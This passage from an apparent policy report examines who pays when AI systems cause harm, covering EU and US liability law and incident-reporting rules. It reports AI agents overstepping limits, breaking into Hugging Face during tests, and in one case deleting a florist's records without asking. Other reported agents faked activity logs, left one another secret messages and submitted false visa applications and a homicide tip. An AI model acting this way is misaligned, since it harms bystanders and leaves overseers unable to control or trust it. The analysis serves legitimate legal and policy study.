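The calculation favors the filter in two ways. First, attackers can also use open-weight models. If three quarters of those the filter blocked got the same help elsewhere, the damage per request would have to exceed about 8,900 dollars to justify the filter. Second, a block in the middle of an attack can delay a defender by far more than 20 minutes.

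Letting verified defenders past the filters would reduce both losses. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, with weaker filters for those it approves, and moved the Glasswing partners to one of them. OpenAI has a similar programme and admitted Hugging Face to it after the break-in. But defenders have to apply before they need help, and the smallest organisations may not know to do so.

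### Who should secure what

Both companies are also trying to reach more defenders. OpenAI's security programme, *Daybreak*, offers defenders 1 billion dollars in credits, ten times Anthropic's April commitment. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the company began putting its models into security firms' products in August. That could help the online shop, which would never scan its own software but might buy a security product that does.

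OpenAI proposes that governments require each party to secure the systems it controls. The shop's host would update its servers, the shop would update its website and restrict access to customers' addresses, and the developer would guard the model and watch for misuse. Each task would go to the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a given harm most cheaply.

Open-source software fits this division badly. curl's maintainers control the code but not the machines that run it, while the companies that own those machines can install a fix but seldom write one. A legal duty on the maintainers would fall largely on volunteers, who could respond by quitting. The developer of a scanning model also has control, over how many reports it sends and how well it checks them. A duty based on that control would require the developer to verify findings, attach a fix to each and send them no faster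 than a project could handle them. The scanner already attached suggested fixes to some of curl's 45 reports, and Stenberg says a few were almost exactly right, though most of the fixes still took human effort.

The US government's June executive order called for a clearinghouse where AI companies and agencies could exchange information about vulnerabilities, according to Insurance Journal. It also sought to make AI security tools easier to get for state and local offices and operators of critical infrastructure. A clearinghouse could spare maintainers some duplicate reports, but someone would still have to write the fixes.

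The companies that rely on open-source software could pay for that work. If the 100,000 organisations in the curl example each gave 60 dollars a year, the price of one hour, they could employ 40 engineers at 150,000 dollars each. No single company has much reason to pay first, because it gets the repaired software either way.

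## From whom can an injured person or business claim compensation?

A company has to pay for harm only if the law gives the injured party a claim against it. An injured customer usually has no contract with the developer, and a bystander has no contract with either company. What they can claim depends on which country's or state's law applies, what kind of loss they suffered and how much they can prove.

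### One assistant, two accidents

Suppose that in January 2027 the online shop launches a new assistant, built on a developer's model, that can take actions as well as answer questions, and that two accidents follow.

A customer asks the assistant why the lid of her pressure cooker won't open. The lid has locked because the pot is still under pressure, but the assistant tells her to pry it off. Boiling soup burns her arm and ruins the tablet she was using to read the advice. Her losses come to 21,000.

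A week later the assistant tries to cancel a duplicate delivery in a booking service that many local businesses share, and deletes a florist's entire customer and order file. The florist, a small company, has never dealt with the shop and has no recent backup. It spends €30,000 (or $30,000) rebuilding the file and loses €50,000 (or $50,000) in sales.

### The customer's claim in the European Union

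The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law that left it unclear whether software was a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a software update that substantially changes a product makes it a new product from the date of the update.

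Liability under the Directive is strict, so the customer has to prove only that a product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it.

#### Whether bad advice is a defective product

The Directive counts software, explicitly including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. It excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. The Directive does not clearly cover the customer's injury, because software produced the advice but the advice itself is information.

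An older case favours the shop. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The shop could argue that its assistant likewise only passed on a mistaken tip.

The customer could reply that the assistant generated its answer as it ran, whereas a newspaper prints what somebody wrote. The Directive's introductory text supports her. It states that software can cause damage "through its execution" and that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm. She probably has the better argument, but courts have yet to apply the new rules to a chatbot.

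If the assistant counts as a product, the court asks whether it was as safe as the public is entitled to expect. The court takes foreseeable misuse into account, and warnings do not make an unsafe product safe. A line under the chat box saying that the assistant can make mistakes would therefore not protect the shop by itself. The customer would not win merely by showing that a newer model gives better answers.

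#### Who counts as the manufacturer

The Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use and one that puts its name on a product somebody else made. The shop would therefore probably count as the assistant's manufacturer, even if a software firm built the assistant and customers use it for free.

The developer can be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component if its model made the assistant defective. The customer can sue either company, or both, for her whole loss. If the developer has no base in the EU, she can also claim compensation from its importer or authorised representative there.

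Liability for open-weight models is less certain. The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects instead. If the shop had used a volunteer group's free model, the customer could sue only the shop. A large company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services would find it harder to claim the exemption.

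A firm that substantially modifies someone else's product also becomes its manufacturer. Unless product safety law sets its own test, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and creates or increases a danger. Writing instructions for a model would rarely meet that test, but training it further on the shop's own data might.

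In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose using one definition of substantial modification for both the AI Act and product liability, so that a firm would become responsible under both at the same time. Their test combines how much computing the change used with whether it created or worsened a risk. They also suggest keeping a copy of the original model for comparison. If the original gives safe advice about pressure cookers and the modified version does not, the fault probably lies in the modification.

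#### Which losses count

Only people, not companies, can claim for their own losses under the Directive, and only for certain kinds of loss.

| Loss | Amount (euros) | Covered by the Directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's medical treatment | 3,000 | Yes |
| Customer's lost wages | 6,000 | Yes |
| Customer's pain and suffering | 10,000 | Yes, if national law compensates it |
| Customer's tablet, used at home and for work | 500 | Yes |
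| Recovering the customer's family photos | 300 | Yes |
| Recovering work files from the tablet | 1,200 | No |
| Rebuilding the florist's file | 30,000 | No |
| Florist's lost sales | 50,000 | No |

The customer can claim up to 19,800 of her 21,000. The tablet counts because she does not use it only for work. The rule for data is stricter and excludes any data used for professional purposes, even if she also uses it privately. If she had a free backup of the photos, she would have no loss to claim for them.

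The florist cannot claim compensation under these rules because it is a company, its data was for business use, and its lost sales are a purely financial loss that did not result from injury or property damage. EU lawmakers excluded professional data because they feared too many lawsuits. The exclusion spares courts from valuing every minor loss of business data, but it also leaves out the kind of damage that AI agents with access to business systems seem most likely to cause.

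Privacy breaches and discrimination do not trigger liability under the Directive either. The sister whose address an earlier assistant gave to a stranger would have to rely on EU data protection law, which provides its own right to compensation.

#### Getting the evidence

The customer has a record of the chat, the shop has the assistant's instructions and logs, and the developer has its test results. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order both companies to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document. It can also require the companies to present the material in a form she can understand. A company can also ask for evidence from her.

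The court presumes that a product was defective if the company refuses to disclose evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Failing to keep logs that the law requires can also count against a company. Once the customer has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect.

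If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She does not have to explain how the model works. The shop and the developer may rebut any of these presumptions, so she could still lose.

#### What the companies can say in reply

The developer's best defence is that the shop's design caused the problem. A component manufacturer is not liable if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product. The developer might show that its model normally warns people not to open a pressurised pot, and that the shop had told the assistant to keep answers short and leave out warnings.

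Either company could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. This argument would be weak here because developers have known for years that models give confident and dangerous advice. Member states may remove this defence for particular kinds of product.

Manufacturers of ordinary goods can often escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the sale. For software, that defence fails if the defect comes from an update, or a missing security update, that was within the manufacturer's control. An attacker's contribution to the harm does not reduce liability either. A court may reduce a customer's compensation if she was at fault herself, for instance because she ignored a warning on the product.

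A company is not liable if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. This defence could rule out claims for accidents during testing, like the one at Hugging Face. Hugging Face could not have claimed anyway, because it is a company.

#### Sharing the bill

No contract, including the developer's standard terms, can limit the customer's rights under the Directive. Contracts still matter when the company that compensated her tries to recover part of the money from the other company. National law governs that recovery.

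Suppose a court would hold the shop 60% responsible and the developer 40%. The customer sues the shop and collects 19,800. The shop then claims 7,920 from the developer, but if their contract caps such claims at the 2,000 the shop has paid in fees so far, the shop bears 17,800. If the customer had sued the developer instead, the developer could claim 11,880 from the shop and bear the remaining 7,920. The shop could therefore pay almost 6,000 more if she sues it rather than the developer.

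The Directive allows a small software firm and a company that uses its software to agree that the company will not seek to recover compensation from the firm. This is meant to protect innovation in small firms. It helps a three-person firm that sells a component to a bank, but not a small business that builds on a large developer's model.

### The florist's claim and the withdrawn directive

The florist can still claim compensation under national law by proving that the shop or the developer was at fault. The losses it can recover vary by country. French law requires anyone whose fault causes damage to compensate for it and has no fixed list of recoverable losses. The main German rule protects specific interests, such as health and property, and does not generally cover purely financial loss, so the florist would have to argue that deleting its file damaged its property.

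It would also have to show that the fault caused the deletion. The shop might admit that it let the assistant delete records without asking anyone, but argue that a bug in the booking service caused the loss.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, was meant to help with this step. It would have kept national fault rules, but once a claimant had proved a relevant fault and shown that it had probably influenced what the AI system did, the court would have presumed a causal link between the two. For systems that were not high-risk, which probably includes the shop's assistant, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought the link excessively difficult to prove. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. People and companies could have used these rules for any loss that national law recognised.

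The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring it back, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that its maker has to pay. She wants a new act that also applies to testing and development, which would cover accidents like the one at Hugging Face.

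Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish politician, answered that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and that parts of it are not yet in force. It makes sense to see how those parts work before adding more. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has also said the Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents.

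The AI Act serves a different purpose from a liability law, though. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them, but a fine does not restore the florist's file. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, told Jahangir that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when large companies run experiments that cause harm. He named Axel Voss among the lawmakers who have spoken about the gaps. Voss belongs to the same centre-right group as Kokalari and has criticised how the Commission enforces the Act, so the disagreement is not strictly along party lines.

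Reviving the 2022 text would help the florist less than some of its supporters suggest. The florist would still have to prove that somebody was at fault, and a German court could still refuse to compensate its lost sales. A law that extended strict liability to business data would help more, but every company that connects software to other companies' systems would face claims it could not easily predict.

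### Why claimants often start with the deployer

The customer knows the shop's name and address but may not know which model its assistant uses. Her dispute with the shop is also simple to explain, because its website gave her dangerous instructions.

A Canadian case shows what a simple claim can achieve. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said Moffatt could buy a ticket at once and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the airline's website said the reduction could not be claimed after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay it.

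Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that handles small claims. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known to trust one page over another. Air Canada had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

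Nobody had to find out who built the chatbot or why it gave the wrong answer. The sum was too small to make a claim against a software supplier worthwhile. The decision does not bind other courts, and an airline's misstatement of its own fares is an easier case than advice about another company's pressure cooker.

In similar cases in the United States, patients are suing health insurers over AI systems that they say wrongly denied treatment their doctors had recommended, according to Axios.

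### Proving carelessness in the United States

The United States has no federal law on compensation for harm from AI. Most claims depend on state law, and the usual claim is negligence. The customer would have to show that the shop or the developer owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused a foreseeable injury.

Her case against the shop looks fairly strong. The shop sells pressure cookers, so it could foresee questions about stuck lids, and it could have had the assistant answer them from the manual. She would need evidence of poor testing, an unreasonable release or weak safeguards to win against the developer, and most of that evidence is in the developer's files.

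Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law. Claimants would then have to prove carelessness while the industry is still working out what counts as careful practice. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it did in computer security.

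A claimant may not always need to explain a model's inner workings to prove fault. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gave the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court may infer fault from the event itself. The customer could argue that a model's advice to force open a pressurised pot is similar. The developer might reply that even a carefully tested model will sometimes give a bad answer, whereas a carefully tested car should not run a red light.

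#### Whether a chatbot is a product

Under American product liability law, a customer can claim compensation for some kinds of defect without proving carelessness. But courts have traditionally applied this law to physical goods and have been reluctant to treat words and ideas as products.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued in a federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had had long conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. She sued the company that made the app, the company's founders and Google. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims go forward. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas or expression in the conversations. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

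The case also concerned Google as an alleged supplier of the underlying technology. American law generally makes a component manufacturer liable if the component is defective, or if the manufacturer took a substantial part in building it into the finished product. The judge found Garcia's allegations on this point sufficient for the claim against Google to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the allegations were true and no appeal court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

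The customer could use *Garcia*, but her claim would be stronger if she argued that the shop designed an assistant that answered safety questions without consulting the manual. If she complained only about what the assistant said, the shop would say that its answers were expression. To claim against the developer, she would have to show that the model itself was defective or that the developer had helped to design the assistant. Selling access to a model through standard terms probably would not be enough.

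#### The supplier as an agent

A supplier can sometimes be liable because it did its customer's work. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley says that Workday's software, which employers use to screen job applicants, rejected him from more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer.

In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, in the legal sense of a company that acts on behalf of another. Mobley alleged that employers had given Workday the task of rejecting some applicants and advancing others, which the judge distinguished from supplying a spreadsheet that a manager uses to sort names. If suppliers like Workday were exempt, employers could avoid anti-discrimination law by delegating hiring decisions to them. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed applicants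 aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

This theory doesn't help the burned customer, because it rests on the wording of federal employment laws. It would be more relevant if the shop used the developer's system to choose staff. Colorado addressed the same problem in a 2026 law that replaced its earlier AI Act. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the law treats lawsuits under the state's anti-discrimination law over important decisions that an automated tool materially influenced. Courts divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each was to blame. If a jury found a hiring tool's developer 70% at fault and the employer 30%, they would bear the loss in those shares.

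### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI faces about a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance, according to Axios. In June Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally (*Complaint*, 2026). Rinkerman (2026) describes it as the first such suit by a state and notes that Florida has also opened a criminal investigation into the company.

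Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) describes a case closer to the customer's, in which a Californian business owner relied on ChatGPT for confidentiality agreements that turned out to be defective. The owner says that OpenAI misrepresented how reliable ChatGPT's advice was. The owner dealt directly with the developer, so there was no shop to sue first. But the loss was financial, so the claim is harder than one for a burned arm.

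Two further suits concern the break-in at Hugging Face. On 29 September, the non-profit law group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The law forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission, or causing such access. LASST also says that OpenAI took data without permission. According to Constantin, it wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI denies that the suit has merit.

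California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed with a lawsuit on 16 November, according to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026). He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. According to his complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. Some of those agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab faces.

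Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the harm, give up its wrongful gains and pay fines of 2,500 dollars per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as a violation, the fines would total 200,000 dollars, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted each person the company had misled, they could be enormous. The fines would not go to Hugging Face or to the people whose records the agents reached.

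### California's bar on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Zaharoff (2026), a lawyer, lists the rule among more than 30 new AI laws in the state. The rule would have defeated Air Canada's argument, and it applies to the shop as well as to the developer.

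The rule removes an excuse without creating a new claim. The florist would still have to prove every part of its case, and the shop could still argue that the deletion was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another party was to blame.

The rule's limits matter in LASST's case because computer crime law requires OpenAI to have acted "knowingly". OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying that its agents acted on their own, but it can say that it did not know what they were doing. LASST therefore has to prove knowledge. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that LASST argues OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards. The warnings of May and June support that argument. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the second alert did not understand what the agents had been doing, which would weaken it.

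The florist would face the same difficulty. California's law lets the owner of damaged data sue for compensation, but the shop did not know that its assistant would touch the florist's file. Negligence would be easier to prove, but American courts often refuse compensation for purely financial loss in negligence cases, and they disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

In September, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Anthropic, which builds AI agents, had warned that liability for autonomous AI remains legally unsettled.

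### What jurors do when they blame the machine

In most American negligence trials, the jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and the judge uses those percentages to calculate how much money is owed. An AI system cannot be a defendant, so a juror who blames it has to assign that blame to someone else.

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 people in the United States through an online research platform to act as jurors. Each read two of four short stories about accidental harm involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping call, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. They first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

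Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some of the blame in at least one. Participants blamed the system in 37% of the answers about the data loss and 10% of those about the weight-loss plan. One participant gave the system 65% of the blame for deleting files without asking, and gave the deployer none because the deployer had not been directly involved in the deletion.

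In the researchers' example of the leaked manuscript, three participants first gave the victim 10%, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI system 15%.

| Participant's second answer | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's whole share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Raised everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Moved blame from the deployer to the others | 25% | 30% | 45% |

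If the deployer should answer for everything its system does, as an employer answers for its staff, only the first of these participants was right. By that standard, blame moved from the AI to the victim, the user or both in 71 of 97 answers (73%). Someone who thinks the remaining parties should share the AI's portion would also accept the middle row. By that looser standard, blame shifted unfairly in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

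The florist's compensation can depend heavily on the share of fault that a jury assigns to it. Participants put an average of 41% of the fault for the data loss on the victim, who had ignored two emails recommending backups and labels. If a jury assigned the florist the same share, the florist would recover 47,200 of its 80,000 dollars in a state that simply deducts the victim's share. Some states bar any claim by a victim who is at least 50% at fault. In those states, the florist would recover 40,800 dollars if the jury found it 49% at fault, but nothing if the jury found it 50% at fault. Four states and the District of Columbia generally bar a victim who is even slightly at fault.

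In the final round, Nguyen and colleagues taught some participants about such rules and showed them how their percentages would change the payments. Only 10 of these participants' 258 answers crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 from participants who had not learned about the rules. Participants whose answers crossed it seldom mentioned money. One repeated their earlier explanation almost word for word but lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49%.

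The researchers conclude that states could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly liable, so that the victim could collect full compensation from whichever of them can pay, without tempting jurors to invent fault. The experiment gives this some support, but each participant read a paragraph alone, whereas real jurors hear lawyers and witnesses and have to agree with one another. Joint liability also would not help a victim when jurors shift the AI's share of the blame to the victim, as participants did in 23 of the 97 answers.

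The study did not include a separate developer because, the researchers explain, developers and deployers are usually companies that can divide the risk by contract, before or after the harm. That reasoning fits a bank better than a shop that has accepted standard terms. An earlier study by Lima and colleagues, which they cite, found that people expected developers to pay more than users. Jurors choosing between the shop and the developer might lean the same way, but this experiment did not test that.

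### Who pays for the two accidents

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Customer (21,000) | The shop, the developer or both, for up to 19,800, without proof of carelessness | Whichever company was careless, for up to 21,000 less her own share of the fault |
| Florist (80,000) | Nobody under the Directive; under national law, whichever company was at fault | Whichever company was careless, less the florist's share, and perhaps nothing for lost sales |

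In the EU the customer would probably sue the shop and win, unless the court treated the assistant's advice as mere information. The developer would pay her directly only if she chose to sue it and the court found the model itself defective. Otherwise the developer would pay whatever the shop could recover from it.

In the United States, her compensation would depend more on the jury and the state. If jurors put 20% of the fault on her, 50% on the shop and 30% on the developer, she would be entitled to $16,800, with the shop owing $10,500 and the developer $6,300. If the shop went bankrupt, she would get only the developer's $6,300 in a state where each company pays only its own share. In a state with joint liability, she could collect the full $16,800 from the developer.

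The florist would struggle to get compensation under either system. Its best claim is against the shop, which let the assistant delete records in a shared service without asking anyone. The booking service may also have to pay if it let one customer's software erase another's file. The florist would have to prove its case with logs that other companies hold, and explain to the court why it had no backup. The developer might well pay nothing, unless the florist could show that the model was prone to deleting things without permission and that the developer had failed to fix this or warn the shop.

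## Who must be told when an AI system has caused harm?

The florist can claim compensation only if it learns that the shop's AI assistant deleted its file, and no AI law would require the shop or the developer to tell the florist. Several new laws require companies to report AI incidents to public authorities, but the authorities mostly keep these reports confidential. The American laws cover only the most serious incidents.

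### What a report is for

A report can warn people who can still limit the damage. Hugging Face's staff spent days reconstructing an attack without knowing whose models were behind it, and a message from OpenAI would have saved them some of that work. A warning has to reach the victim within hours.

Reports also help authorities and other developers learn how AI systems fail. In draft guidance on high-risk systems, the European Commission (2025) wrote that reporting lets authorities order corrections promptly and builds public trust. Authorities and developers learn more from a full account after a month than from two sentences on the first day.

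Claimants and insurers need reports as evidence. A bystander cannot sue until they know whose model caused the harm, and an insurer cannot price a risk accurately without knowing how often it occurs. If 40 break-ins happened in a year and an insurer based its price on the four it had heard of, it would charge about a tenth of what it would have to pay out.

### Five sets of rules

| Rules and starting date | Who reports to whom | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who else must hear | Maximum penalty |
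|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (January 2026) | Developers of the largest models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Nobody | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (January 2027) | The same developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened; 24 hours as in California | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
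| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (August 2025, with fines from August 2026) | Developers of the most capable models, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Nobody | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (December 2027) | The system's supplier, to the authority in the country where the incident happened | A "serious incident" | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | Nobody, though a deployer that finds an incident must tell the supplier | Set by each member state |
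| EU Cyber Resilience Act (September 2026) | A digital product's manufacturer, to a national security team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | An attack that uses a vulnerability in the product, or a severe incident affecting its security | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 hours, final report later | Affected users of the product | 2.5% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

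The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, a number with 26 zeros. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's files that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one event)
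- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, uses the same four. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI. Illinois has enacted a similar law, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes. California and New York require every developer above the computing threshold to report, but they fine only those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars, so smaller developers face no fine for failing to report.

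Both states exempt the reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. An injured company can submit a report itself, but neither state's office has to review it.

The EU's AI Act sets a vague reporting deadline, "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets specific ones for developers that choose to sign it. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for a breach of fundamental rights law or serious harm to health, property or the environment. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

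The law firm Freshfields explains that an incident can count as serious under the high-risk rules even if it leads to harm indirectly, so a wrong recommendation that a doctor follows could count. These are the only rules in the table that require a deployer to pass information to the company that supplied its system. They do not require the supplier to warn its other customers.

The Cyber Resilience Act, which was written for software security in general, is the only law in the table that requires a company to tell the people affected. The company only has to tell the product's users, so the Act would not help the florist, which never used the shop's assistant.

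Data protection law covers some bystanders whom the AI laws leave out. In the EU, the shop would have to tell the sister that it had leaked her address if the leak put her at high risk. It might do so if the stranger had been looking for her.

### The rules applied to Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face happened during internal testing, harmed an outside company and caused no physical injuries. Suppose all five sets of rules had been in force on 20 July, by which time OpenAI had linked its models to the attack.

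In California and New York, only the deception category could have applied. Arnold and Llerena examined its conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). In July, they thought it unclear whether the models had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every available means to solve the task. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make deception much easier to argue.

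The exception for tests in California's AI law probably would not have excused OpenAI. It covers only tests designed to bring out the deception itself, and OpenAI was measuring hacking skill. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports, however, that the law expressly excludes evaluations like OpenAI's.

The hardest condition to meet is a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that the break-in caused limited financial harm, far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses the act describes. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". If it had, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to report in New York and until 4 August in California.

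The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, lists cyberattacks among the breaches developers must report, so the deadline would have been 25 July. However, the AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never released the prototype. A report on the part played by GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale that month, therefore seems more likely to be required.

The high-risk rules would not have applied, because neither model was a high-risk system. The Cyber Resilience Act might have required a report from JFrog, whose software contained weaknesses that the models exploited. JFrog would have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, and also tell affected customers. However, the act refers to exploitation by a "malicious actor", and a court would have to decide whether a model in a test qualifies.

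None of these rules would have made OpenAI tell Hugging Face. OpenAI did pass on stolen credentials on 20 July and confirmed publicly the next day that its models were responsible. Once it knew, it acted faster than California, New York or the Code would have required, but it took a week to find out. The deadlines run from the time a company learns of an incident, so a company that monitors its tests badly has more time to report.

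### What the authorities have received

No formal incident report about the Hugging Face break-in is public. California keeps such reports confidential, so one may have been filed there, but Snow's answer suggests the state did not expect one. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

The European Commission appears to have heard informally about incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes an official who told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public.

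The Commission has confirmed that OpenAI filed a formal report about a different incident. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to send one another messages. The public learned of this from Reuters months later. The Commission would not say when OpenAI filed the report, so outsiders can't judge whether the company met the duty to report without undue delay.

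California officials learned more by demanding information than by waiting for reports. The attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, before suing the company in November. His complaint revealed more than 80 losses of control in OpenAI's tests.

### Anthropic's false submissions

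On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the US State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report that the department processed none of them and that nobody had hacked its systems. Philadelphia police said an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a homicide.

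Anthropic discovered these incidents in late September and took roughly two weeks to tell the government. The first application had gone unnoticed for more than four months. Anthropic published a report on 9 October that confirmed the Philadelphia case but gave no details about the other agencies. The company later changed how it tests its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

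The harm was small, and no state's definition of a critical safety incident would have covered it. It still burdened the recipients, because somebody has to check a tip about a killing, and checking a false one takes time away from real ones.

The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded the same day by announcing that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. It told Anthropic to be fully open with the public and the organisations involved, and to provide "remediation services" to those organisations and any Americans who had been harmed. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," the task force's leaders wrote.

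This order goes further than any law in the table because it covers victims and requires the developer to help them. In the Hugging Face case, it would have obliged OpenAI to help with the repairs from the start.

The statement's legal force is doubtful. It mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers but cites no statute, and Curi and colleagues note that it does not explain how the government would enforce the order or what the penalties would be. It also leaves "incidents" undefined. Read literally, it would require the maker of Andrew's model to report that an agent had removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. Developers will have to guess which incidents to report, and cautious ones may send the government many trivial reports.

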